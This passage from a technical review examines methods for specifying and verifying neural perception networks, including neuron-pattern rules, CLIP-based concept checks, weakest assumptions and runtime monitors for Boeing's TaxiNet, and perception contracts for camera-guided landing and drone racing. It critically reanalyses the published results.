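| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation is fast and lets every input vary, but its formulas are more than five times as long as the interval explanations. In the pairwise comparisons, the regions from the two methods typically overlapped without either containing the other.

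Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas are too complicated to read. Removing every inequality the proof didn't need shortened them from 51 inequalities to about six on average and took eight seconds per patient. The same reduction ran out of time on a 15-input network that estimates obesity levels. For MNIST, the formulas averaged between 209 and more than 67,000 inequalities, depending on the algorithm, and minimising them also failed.

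Another of their strategies varies only two inputs and fixes the rest at one patient's values, so that a doctor can see the region on a plot. Labbaf and colleagues remark that some of the resulting relationships resemble real-world phenomena, and give the example of a high risk that goes with increasing age and *decreasing* blood pressure. The second half should make a doctor suspicious, because high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor for heart attacks. A reviewer couldn't raise this objection if the condition were given as a list of neurons. The formula may well describe the network correctly, in which case the network or its training data needs a closer look.

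### Rules for features that people have labelled

For camera images, the inputs have no useful names. *Feature-guided analysis*, which Gopinath and colleagues list among the applications of Prophecy, gets names from people, who label each image in a set according to whether it shows a feature, such as a shadow or a parked vehicle. Mining then works as before, with the presence of the feature as the label, and produces rules such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present".

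The original experiments used TaxiNet, which tracks the centre line of a runway from camera images, and YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects for autonomous driving. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, couldn't repeat these experiments because TaxiNet belongs to Boeing and the retrained version of YOLOv4-Tiny wasn't available. They rewrote the software and tested it on MNIST and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma. The table gives averages over the best rule for each feature, measured on test images.

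| Data | Features | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (450 images) | 12 | 77% | 62% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (4,000 images) | 8 | 74% | 32% | 18.1 |
| MNIST | 14 | 99.6% | 60% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 6 | 99.4% | 46% | 14.0 |

Formica and colleagues suggest that the higher precision supports wider use of the method, including in safety-critical systems, but their two datasets pose an easier problem than those systems would. The MNIST features are single digits or sets of digits, such as "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9, and the network was trained to tell digits apart. The lymphoma features are the three diagnoses and pairs of them, and the researchers kept only image patches that an existing network for this task had classified with a score above 95%. Features such as a shadow on a runway or a moving pedestrian are harder, because they needn't correspond to anything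 the network has to output.

The TaxiNet average also hides large differences between rules. The rule for "shadow present" had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69%. The rule for an aircraft positioned on the centre line was right only 13.5% of the time. The rule for "no skid marks" was never right, and only five training images had supported it. The rule for "centre line present" had a recall of 100% and a precision of 93%, but a rule that matched every image would score the same if 93% of the images showed a centre line.

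Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the rule is used. Suppose we want to prove that the network reports a vehicle whenever the image shows one. We replace "the image shows a vehicle" with the neuron rule for that feature and use a solver to check whether the rule implies the output. A successful proof applies only to images that match the rule. For YOLOv4-Tiny, the rule matches 59% of the test images with vehicles, so recall limits the claim. Precision matters when the rule decides which images to accept. If a monitor accepted only images matching "centre line present", at 93% precision, 7% of the images it accepted would have no centre line.

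*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) combines rules, which can raise recall. Retraining the network is a further difficulty because the rules have to be learned and measured again, although the feature names stay the same. When Formica and colleagues analysed five versions of one lymphoma network, each trained on a different part of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

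Labelling images by hand is slow, but a vision-language model can do much of the work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP for this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, called its *embedding*, and is trained so that matching images and captions have embeddings that point in similar directions. To represent the concept "metallic", the researchers average the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure the strength of the concept in an image by the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's embedding.

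Their specifications compare strengths. For example, "if the network predicts *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*" would show that the network calls something a truck for a sensible reason.

Mangal and colleagues analyse a different network, ResNet18, which sorts photographs into ten classes and has its own embedding w, also with 512 numbers. They fit a linear map z = Mw + d that predicts an image's CLIP embedding z from w. If p and q are the concept vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, then wheels is stronger than ears when z·p/|z| > z·q/|z|. The length |z| cancels, which leaves (Mw + d)·(p − q) > 0, a linear inequality in w. The last step of the network, from w to the ten class scores, is also linear. Checking a specification over a box of embeddings is therefore a linear program, which takes at most a few seconds.

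The proof depends on several assumptions about the concept model:

- *CLIP's direction for a concept matches what people mean by the word.* Mangal and colleagues test this with 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as wheels over wings for trucks. Most held for a large share of the test images they should apply to, but comparisons involving the concept "text" did badly for trucks. They try to prove only those that hold on more than 95% of the training images.
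- *The linear map is accurate.* It accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test images. In one case, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the image, but the embedding predicted from ResNet18 gave "ship".
- *The box contains the embeddings of the images that matter.* The researchers build the box from the ranges seen in the available images, as Prophecy does, so a new image may fall outside it.

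The second assumption affects what the words mean. After mapping, "wheels is stronger than ears" describes ResNet18's internal representation of the picture, which may differ from the picture itself. An engineer wants this description for debugging, but it is not enough on its own to support a claim about the road ahead.

The specifications also run in the opposite direction from a precondition, going from the prediction to a claim about concepts. The language can also express the reverse, such as "if the image is metallic and has wheels but no ears, the network predicts *truck* or *car*". Mangal and colleagues note that a solver can handle such properties too, but they concentrate on those that start from the prediction.

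### Readable or provable

Little evidence supports the claims that these conditions are readable. Formica and colleagues say their rules are likely to be interpretable because they are compact, although the rule for "circle" has 52 conditions. Labbaf and colleagues cite the regions' shapes and sizes to argue that their explanations are more meaningful for the user. Neither group bases its conclusion on a test with readers. A simple test could show engineers a condition and some new inputs, then ask them which inputs satisfy it and what the network will do. The experts' review of the ACAS Xu properties comes closest to this, but Gopinath and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or whether they rejected any properties.

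For perception networks, readable conditions such as "the image shows a runway" or "the image shows a centre line" have no formula over pixels, so no solver can prove that they match a neuron pattern, and the connection has to be statistical. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are already named physical quantities.

One can split the claim that images with a given feature satisfy the postcondition into two parts. A solver proves that the neuron pattern implies the postcondition, and a test measures how often images with the feature match the pattern. If 300 new images with a centre line all match, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such images match, and the proof guarantees the postcondition for those that do.

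We could, however, have found the same 99% without a proof by running the network on the same 300 images and checking the postcondition directly. The proof is useful mainly during operation, when a monitor can check the neuron pattern for each new image. Whenever the pattern matches, the postcondition is certain to hold for that image. People then only have to read the name of the feature, so the length of the neuron rule matters much less. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) pursues this direction with vision-language models.

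Mangal and colleagues instead let the concept model define the words. Their proofs are exact, but sound only under that definition. They concede that their assumptions are strong, and defend them as a way to make progress on an otherwise intractable problem. They also expect larger vision-language models to represent concepts better. That would make the definitions more trustworthy, but a solver still couldn't prove the link between a word and an image.

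Putting a condition into readable terms is easier when the images come from a simulator, because engineers set variables such as the time of day and don't have to infer them from pixels.

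## Deriving what the system needs from a perception network

The methods so far need a postcondition, and it is hard to choose one for a perception network. No network can satisfy the requirement that every estimate be exactly right, though this would keep a well-designed system safe. A limit on the average error is more realistic, but one bad estimate at the wrong moment can still take an aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate the requirement from the rest of the system. They work out which estimates the aircraft cannot tolerate in each situation and require the network to avoid only those.

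### The assume-guarantee rule

An aircraft that steers by camera has four components that work in a loop. The sensor captures an image, the perception network estimates the aircraft's state from it, the controller chooses a steering command, and the dynamics determine how the aircraft moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the controller and the dynamics as one subsystem, M1, which engineers can model with standard methods. The sensor and the network form the other subsystem, M2. Nobody has a precise model of M2, because it includes the weather, the light and a network with very many weights. The two subsystems share only two kinds of events, M1's updates to the true state and M2's estimates of it.

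Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about these shared events. The *assume-guarantee rule* has two premises:

1. M1 satisfies P whenever it is part of a system that satisfies A.
2. M2 satisfies A.

If both premises are true, the complete system satisfies P. The assumption A is a postcondition for the network, and proving premise 2 discharges it.

The rule works for any A, but a strict assumption makes premise 1 easy to prove and premise 2 practically impossible. The weakest assumption is the most permissive one for which premise 1 still holds, so the network has to satisfy only what safety requires.

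### A model of the taxiing aircraft

The case study uses Boeing's TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centre line in metres) and heading error (its angle to that line in degrees) from each image. For safety, the industry partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

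Păsăreanu and colleagues divide position and heading into three intervals each. Position 0 is the left part of the taxiway (more than 2.7 metres left of the line), 1 is the centre and 2 is the right. Heading 0 is roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees), 1 is left and 2 is right. The pair (2, 2) describes an aircraft on the right of the taxiway and pointing right.

The controller looks only at the latest estimate:

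| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Turn left | (1, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2) |
| Go straight | (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) |
| Turn right | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The printed controller code lists (0, 0) instead of (1, 0) under "go straight". This must be a misprint, because the assumption generated from the model groups the estimates as shown here.

The dynamics give the next true state for each command. The aircraft starts at (1, 0), and "error" means it breaks one of the two limits.

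| True state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | error | error | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | error | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | error |
| (2, 2) | (2, 0) | error | error |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | error |
| (1, 1) | error | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The states (0, 2) and (2, 1) are missing because the aircraft never reaches them in this model.

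Before deriving an assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, so that they can fix any faults in the controller first. The model passes, but this check tests very little because the aircraft starts at (1, 0) and correct estimates keep it there. The two tables show the stronger result that correct estimates bring the aircraft back to (1, 0) from each of the other six states in at most three steps.

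### Computing the weakest assumption

The algorithm represents each component as a *labelled transition system*, a set of states connected by arrows with the names of events on them. When two components run together, they take shared events at the same time and all other events independently. The user also chooses which of the shared events the assumption may mention. The algorithm then has five steps:

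1. **Add the error state.** Combine M1 with the complement of P, an automaton that moves to an error state as soon as something violates P. Then hide every event that the assumption may not mention. For TaxiNet, this hides the steering commands.
2. **Propagate errors backward.** If a hidden event or an update of the true state leads from some state to the error state, mark that state as an error too, and repeat. Stop at estimates, because a different estimate could have avoided the error.
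3. **Determinise.** Merge all the states that M1 could be in after the same visible events. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. **Complete.** Add a harmless "sink" state and send to it every event that M1 never produces at that point. The assumption then places no restriction on events that can't happen.
5. **Remove the error state** and every arrow that leads to it. The remaining transition system is the assumption.

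Suppose the true state is (2, 2) and the network produces the estimate (1, 0). The controller goes straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Both events are hidden, so step 2 moves the error back to the estimate. Step 5 then deletes the arrow for that estimate, so the assumption forbids (1, 0) in this situation.

The original algorithm by Giannakopoulou and colleagues propagated errors only over hidden events. Păsăreanu and colleagues had to propagate them over updates of the true state as well, because the network reads the aircraft's position but doesn't control it. Without this change, the assumption could prevent an accident by excluding dangerous aircraft positions, which no perception network can do.

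The result is the weakest assumption because the algorithm forbids a sequence of events only if M1 could violate P afterwards. A network that satisfies the assumption therefore keeps the system safe, and one that breaks it can cause a violation. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove both claims for when the assumption may refer to true states as well as estimates.

The version published in the conference volume *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, 2023) adds that the assumption restricts only incorrect estimates, since the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. This is true for TaxiNet, as looking up the correct estimate for each of the seven states confirms, but the reasoning doesn't hold for every system. An early mistake could take a system to a state where even a correct estimate leads to an error, and the check with perfect perception would not cover that state.

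### An assumption over the estimates alone

An aircraft can't use the full assumption as a monitor during operation, because it would need to know its true position, which the perception network only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate another assumption that uses only the estimates. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of M1. In its initial state, for example, the assumption allows the network to produce (0, 2), (1, 0) or (2, 1) any number of times, since all three make the aircraft go straight along the centre line.

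An assumption is the weakest only among those that use the same events. With fewer visible events, step 3 merges more states, and one dangerous state in a merged group is enough to forbid an estimate. Suppose we change the model so that the aircraft starts at either (0, 0) or (2, 0), and the monitor can't observe which. Turning left is an error from (0, 0) and turning right is an error from (2, 0), so the monitor can allow only estimates that make the aircraft go straight. If the possible starting states are (0, 1) and (2, 2), no command is safe in both, and the monitor has to reject every estimate. An assumption that could also use the true state would still allow a suitable estimate in each case.

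In the actual case study, hiding the true state loses no information. The aircraft has one known starting state and each command has exactly one result, so the sequence of estimates determines the true state at every step. The seven states of the assumption correspond to the seven true states in the table above.

The scaling experiment fits this explanation. Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with up to 101 position intervals, always with three headings. At the finest setting, M1 had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, two fewer than the 303 combinations of position and heading. Generating the assumption took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption is also two states smaller than the number of combinations in the other six rows of their results. They conclude that the method can handle networks with hundreds of possible outputs, and that the assumptions are small enough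 for efficient monitoring.

But this also means the monitor works by dead reckoning. It takes the known starting position, applies the command that follows from each estimate, and calculates where the aircraft must now be. An aircraft that moved this predictably could steer by the same calculation and wouldn't need a camera. Wind, tyre grip and uneven ground make a real aircraft's next state uncertain, so a realistic model would allow several results for each command. The monitor would then have to track a growing set of possible positions, as in the example with two starting states. A monitor that can also read the true position from another sensor avoids this problem, an option Păsăreanu and colleagues mention.

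### Requirements for single images

The assumption over both true states and estimates is more useful before deployment, because engineers know the true state for images from a simulator or a labelled dataset. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract *local specifications* from it, each giving the acceptable estimates for one true state. For every point in the automaton where some estimate leads to the error state, their procedure collects the estimates that don't and looks up the true state that led to that point.

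For the true state (2, 2), turning left is the only safe command. Three estimates lead to it, which gives this specification:

*If the true state is (2, 2), the estimate must be (1, 2), (2, 0) or (2, 2).*

In the original units, if the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must output the correct position, the correct heading, or both. If only one is correct, the other must be a central position or a straight heading, not a position or heading to the left.

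Of the other true states, (0, 1) also allows three estimates, the ones that make the aircraft turn right. States (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) each allow six of the nine estimates. State (1, 0) allows all nine, so it needs no specification.

If the network satisfies every local specification, it also satisfies the full assumption, and the system is safe. In some other systems, a network can satisfy the assumption without satisfying every local specification. This can happen when the same true state occurs at several points in the automaton, for instance because the controller has a memory. The procedure then produces one specification for each point, and the network has to satisfy all of them at once. For TaxiNet, each true state leads to a single such point, so the local specifications are no stricter than the assumption.

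These specifications are easy to read, and one can test them on images in any order, whereas the assumption over estimates needs a sequence. They also measure something different from accuracy. In her keynote at the same conference, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu gives TaxiNet's average errors as 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. If an aircraft is 7.9 metres right of the line and points 20 degrees to the right, an estimate of 2.6 metres left and 20 degrees right is wrong by more than ten metres but leads to the correct command. If the aircraft is 2.8 metres right of the line and points 12 degrees to the right, an estimate of 2.6 metres right and 11 degrees right is off by only 0.2 metres and 1 degree, but it falls into the intervals (1, 0) and violates the specification.

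The last example also shows how coarse the model is. It treats an aircraft 2.8 metres from the line as one step away from leaving the taxiway, even though the taxiway extends to 8 metres, because everything from 2.7 to 8 metres is a single state. With finer intervals, the specification would require less of the network near the centre and stay strict at the edge.

The industry partner uses the specifications to help work out requirements for the network. As future work, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training the network with the specifications, so that it would only have to produce an acceptable estimate for each image instead of the exact one. Checking whether the real network meets the specifications requires data about the network.

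### How soon a monitor would stop the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to find out how often a monitor would interrupt normal operation. They recorded how often the network gave each estimate for each true position and heading. For an aircraft on the right of the taxiway, for example, it reported "right" 60.2% of the time and "centre" the rest. They added these probabilities to the model of the controller and dynamics, together with a monitor that blocks the system at the first estimate the assumption forbids. In practice, the aircraft would then switch to a fail-safe mode, such as handing control to a human operator.

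PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in models of this kind, confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either safety limit. It also calculated the probability that the monitor would have stopped the aircraft within a given number of steps. This probability approached 1 for both versions of the network, but grew much more slowly for the more accurate one.

The limit of 1 is expected, because a forbidden estimate will eventually occur if it always remains possible, however good the network is. How soon this happens matters more, and we can calculate it from the probabilities in the paper's appendix. When the aircraft is at (1, 0), there is a 29% chance that the network makes it turn right by mistake. This takes it to (2, 2), where there is a 26% chance that the next estimate is forbidden. When we include all seven states in the calculation, the monitor has about a 49% chance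 of stopping the aircraft within ten estimates and about an 88% chance within 30. On average, it stops the aircraft after 15 estimates.

In this model, the monitor never stops the aircraft unnecessarily, because every estimate it blocks would have led to an error on the next command. The same figures therefore give the probability that an aircraft without a monitor leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A more permissive monitor would let these errors happen. To keep the aircraft moving, engineers would have to improve the network or change the controller so that it doesn't act on a single estimate.

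A monitor like this is therefore useful only if stops are rare and stopping is safe. Blocking a command is always safe in the model because the aircraft freezes before carrying it out. A real aircraft would already be near the edge and pointing outward, and it would need some distance to brake. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The calculation is more convincing as a design tool, since it converts a difference in accuracy between two networks into a difference in how long they could operate before a failure.

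The absolute figures also depend on the model's simplifying assumptions that errors in position and heading are independent of each other and that errors at one step are independent of those at the next. Consecutive images usually share the same light and marks on the ground, so a real network that makes an error on one image will often make an error on the next. Failures could therefore come in clusters, with longer safe periods between them.

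### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee applies to the model of the aircraft, which Păsăreanu and colleagues built by hand. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier study of the same system, describes the model as simple and discrete, and leaves continuous motion and continuous network outputs for future work.

A proof about the model carries over to the aircraft only if every movement of the aircraft corresponds to a movement in the model, and this model doesn't meet that standard. In the model, an aircraft at (1, 0) that goes straight stays at (1, 0). But heading 0 includes every angle up to about 11.7 degrees. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, points 10 degrees to the right and holds its course will be 8 metres from the line after travelling about 46 metres. The assumption would allow the network to report (1, 0) the whole way. Finer position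 intervals alone would not solve this, because the scaling experiment kept the same three headings.

The problem lies in the model, since the algorithm would find the weakest assumption for a better model just as well. A sound model would include a transition from (1, 0) to its neighbours when the aircraft goes straight. The assumption would then be stricter, and the version that uses only the estimates might become too strict to use, so it is hard to tell from this case study how permissive the weakest assumption would be for a real aircraft.

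Păsăreanu and colleagues also compare their monitor with *shielding*, which checks a controller's commands instead of the network's estimates. They argue that checking estimates can prevent errors earlier. For TaxiNet, the advantage is small, because the controller has no memory and each estimate leads directly to one command. A shield that knew the true state could block the same errors one event later. Every state in the table has at least one safe command, so the shield could also replace the dangerous command with a safe one and let the aircraft continue.

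### Continuous signals and several components

Păsăreanu and colleagues expect their approach to extend to hybrid automata, which combine discrete steps with continuous motion. They also want to handle systems with several networks, such as one for a camera and one for lidar, by splitting the assumption into a separate assumption for each network.

There is no single best way to make such a split. Suppose an aircraft is safe as long as at least one of its two networks gives a correct estimate. An engineer can require the camera network to be correct and place no requirement on the lidar network, or the reverse. Each choice is as permissive as possible, but neither is weaker than the other, so the engineer has to decide which network must be correct.

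Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, derive a requirement for one missing component when several others are fixed. Their requirements describe real-valued signals over time, such as "the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second". Each fixed component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. The most permissive requirement for the missing component is the *quotient* of the system's contract by those of the fixed components:

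- The missing component may assume whatever the system as a whole may assume, and that each fixed component keeps its guarantee as long as its own assumption holds.
- It must deliver the system's guarantee and also satisfy the assumptions of all the fixed components.

Engineers often forget the fixed components' assumptions when they write such requirements by hand. In the case study, a warehouse robot has to keep at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. The missing component is the controller, and the perception system is fixed. The perception system's contract guarantees that observations are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the worker by no more than 0.30 metres, but only if the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view. In the TaxiNet model, the aircraft's motion doesn't affect image quality, so no such dependence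 can arise.

Damera and colleagues tested the derived requirement on 384 controllers. Twelve met it, and all 12 kept the worker safe when the fixed components performed as badly as their contracts allow. Many more, 112, met a requirement that described only the robot's task and assumed the other components were perfect, but 88 of these were unsafe under the same conditions. One of those 88 completed all 30 ordinary test runs without a problem. In conditions chosen to be difficult but still within the contracts, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres.

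The quotient has the same difficulty with hidden information as the TaxiNet monitor, because it can refer to signals that the missing component doesn't receive, such as the true distance to the worker. Damera and colleagues therefore replace it with a stricter requirement on the reported distance, which includes a margin for measurement error, delay and movement. The menu contains at least 24 safe controllers, and the stricter requirement rejects at least half of them. A quotient can also be impossible to implement. The localisation system in the case study needs the robot to have turned slowly for two seconds before every stop. A controller that turned quickly at other times would need advance notice of each stop, so the solution was to make the robot always turn slowly.

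The robot's safety depends on the bounds in these contracts, which come from design choices and measurements on the simulated robot. The theory replaces the hand-built transition system with hand-written contracts, which is an improvement if engineers find contracts easier to measure and defend than transition systems.

Other studies handle continuous motion by modelling the camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses the taxiing aircraft in continuous time and builds on earlier work that replaces the camera with a generative network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a generative model, which produces an observation from the true state and a random input. Both verify a particular network with a particular substitute for the camera. Their results can be stronger than an assumption that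 nobody has proved the network meets, but they hold for the real system only if the substitute produces every image that matters. Replacing the network also means repeating the proof, whereas a weakest assumption stays valid as long as the controller and dynamics don't change.

### Replacing the assumption with a probability

An assumption also gives no information about a system that sometimes violates it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) make this objection to contracts in general. They also model TaxiNet probabilistically, but build a separate model for each environment condition, because the network's heading estimates are 91.25% accurate on bright images and only 53.87% on dark ones.

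They call a fixed number of steps in one condition a *scenario*. For each scenario, they calculate a list b with the probability of reaching an error from each starting state. If x lists the probability that the aircraft starts in each state, the overall probability of an error is x·b, the sum of the products. The weakest precondition on the starting distribution is therefore x·b ≤ ε, where ε is the highest error probability allowed. This is Dijkstra's idea with probabilities in place of true and false.

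We can apply this to a single-step scenario using the probabilities from the PRISM experiment. The probability of an error is zero from (1, 0) and 0.257 from (2, 2). If the aircraft can start only in these two states and the limit is 5%, the probability of starting at (2, 2) must be no more than 0.05/0.257, or about 19%.

Error probabilities are also easy to combine across scenarios. The probability of an error in two consecutive scenarios is the probability of an error in the first, plus the probability of no error in the first and an error in the second. Watson and colleagues add rules that bound the error probability when the number and order of scenarios are unknown in advance, as when an aircraft taxis in and out of shadow.

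This method quantifies the effect of imperfect perception and works for networks of any size, because it only needs to run them. However, it takes the network's error rates as an input instead of deriving a requirement on the network. If the recorded images don't represent operating conditions, the result can be too high or too low. The two methods work well together because developers can use local specifications to identify which errors to remove, and the probabilistic model to estimate how much the remaining errors matter.

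### From estimates back to images

Weakest assumptions do well on two of the three tests from the first section. A person can read the local specifications for TaxiNet in a minute, and the specifications allow every acceptable behaviour of the modelled system. They only partly pass the third test, checkability, because a monitor can recognise a forbidden estimate immediately, but no solver can prove that the network will never produce one.

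No formula describes the set of images that the camera might take from a given true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a *perception contract* as an over-approximation of the perception system that preserves the safety of the whole system. The same problem arises with these contracts, so here too engineers use recorded data to check that the real network conforms to the contract.

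## Finding the environments in which a perception guarantee holds

A perception network that tracks a runway well at noon may lose it when the sun is low. Engineers can vary the sun's angle in a simulator and record how the network's errors change. The conditions they infer this way describe the world rather than the image, and might limit the light, the fog, the distance to another vehicle or the position from which an aircraft starts its approach.

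### Conformance and sufficiency

A perception contract M gives, for every true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set two requirements for a contract, both relative to a chosen set of environments:

- *Conformance*: in every state and every one of these environments, the system's actual estimate lies in M(x).
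- *Sufficiency*, which they call correctness: the control loop stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) it receives.

If both hold, the real system is safe in all of these environments. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve and sufficiency harder.

Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, so a true offset x and an estimate y lead to a new offset of x − 0.5y. If estimates are wrong by at most r metres, the new offset is at most 0.5|x| + 0.5r. At the edge of the permitted range, where |x| = 1, this bound is within 1 metre only if r is at most 1.

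Now suppose the network's errors reach 0.6 metres in clear weather and 1.4 metres in fog. A contract for both conditions needs r = 1.4, which isn't sufficient because at x = 1, an estimate of −0.4 moves the vehicle to 1.2 metres. A contract for clear weather alone can use r = 0.6, which meets both requirements, so the inferred condition is "clear weather".

The weakest assumption for this loop is that y lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. This assumption depends only on the controller and the vehicle's motion, as it did for the taxiing aircraft. A contract also depends on the network's recorded errors, so we can use the contract to find where those errors are small enough.

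### Fitting a contract and dropping environments

Li and colleagues define each M(x) as a ball of estimates. They sample true states and environments, render the images and run the perception system on them. They use ordinary regression to find the centre of the ball, which is the typical estimate for each state, including any systematic bias. The radius comes from quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the errors stays below.

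By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples are enough to ensure that the measured conformance is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500 samples.

Their algorithm, DaRePC, uses these contracts to search for safe environments:

1. Fit a contract over all the environments under consideration.
2. Take a set of starting states and compute every state that the system could reach if each estimate came from the contract.
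3. If all of these states meet the safety requirement, accept the starting states.
4. If at some moment none of them do, stop and report the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. If only some of them do, split the starting states into two smaller sets, drop environments where the estimates are far from the truth, fit a new contract and return to step 2.

The algorithm never drops the *nominal* environment, in which engineers already know the system can succeed. Li and colleagues prove that the search ends if the contract conforms and approaches the network's actual behaviour as the environments shrink towards the nominal one, and if the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

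The printed algorithm doesn't recheck starting states that it accepted under an earlier contract, and these remain safe only if every later contract lies inside the earlier one. The contracts that Li and colleagues plot after zero, three and six refinements are nested in this way, but refitting doesn't guarantee it. Repeating step 2 for all the accepted states with the final contract would fix the problem.

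### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The first case study is an aircraft that uses a camera to land. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. Li and colleagues vary the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale and the sun's angle relative to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The nominal environment has a light level of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0.

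DaRePC removed many of the environments with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as one might expect. It also removed light levels from 0.95 to 1.1, which are close to nominal, where the sun's angle is between 0.25 and 0.4 radians. There the glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. It kept light levels from 0.4 to 0.6 at the same angles, because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. A handwritten condition such as "ambient light of at least 0.6" would wrongly include the region with glare and exclude the dim one.

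The second case study is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions and gives more weight to those that match the camera image. The simulator renders the camera images with a neural model of the real laboratory.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Environment factors | Ambient light, sun angle | Fog, ambient light |
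| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe test runs in the environments kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe test runs in the environments dropped | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For the drone, the environments that were kept form a rough ball around clear, bright conditions. The particle filter also uses earlier images, so its error depends on the route as well as the current position. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, and the contract may not hold on a different path.

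The results also depend on where the aircraft starts. The landing analysis succeeded when the aircraft started within 5 metres of the centre line and at a height of 118 to 122 metres. When Li and colleagues widened the height range to 100–140 metres, the algorithm returned a counterexample after splitting the set of starting states five times and shrinking the set of environments eight times. All 30 simulations from this counterexample violated the requirement.

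### Which step is proved

The proof establishes sufficiency, meaning that in the model of the aircraft and its controller, every sequence of estimates that the contract permits leads to a safe landing. Conformance to the contract is measured on samples. The theorem that combines sufficiency and conformance requires every estimate to conform, but the target for the landing system is that 90% of them do.

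In the 30 test landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates lay inside the contract. The other 410 or so average nearly 14 per landing. If every landing had at least one estimate outside the contract, the theorem applied to none of the landings. One landing left the set of states that the analysis had computed but was still safe.

The safe landings are therefore the main evidence about the real perception code. Thirty runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, but a landing system needs a far lower rate. The proof is still useful because it shows how much error the loop can tolerate and which environments are worth testing.

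A smaller weakness is that Li and colleagues measure the contract's conformance on the same samples they use to fit it. With 40,000 samples and simple curves, this probably has only a slight effect on the conformance figure. The test landings also gave a higher figure, 98.6%, although their states were sampled differently.

### Reading a contract backwards

During operation, the system has only an estimate of the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore learn a map from the estimate to a set that should contain the true state. They used this map to land a real quadcopter on a pad that it located by camera.

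A small neural network takes the drone's state and the estimated position of the pad and returns an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that don't contain the true position. It also penalises large ellipsoids, since a large enough one would always contain it. The drone lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside the target box, which measures 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres. Otherwise it flies to the near side of the ellipsoid and takes another measurement.

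The drone landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that relied on its first estimate failed in nine. Sun and colleagues point out that new measurements aren't always more accurate, so the drone might never land.

They also derive a bound on how often the ellipsoid misses, but it is not very informative at this scale. It includes the term (12/α)L√(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, N the number of training samples, L a measure of how sharply the output responds to the parameters, and α a training setting. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the square root is about 1.5, so the bound on the miss rate exceeds 100% unless L is very small compared with α. The test flights are better evidence, with a reported miss rate of 0.19%. That figure doesn't quite fit the description of about 300 measurements per test, because a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%.

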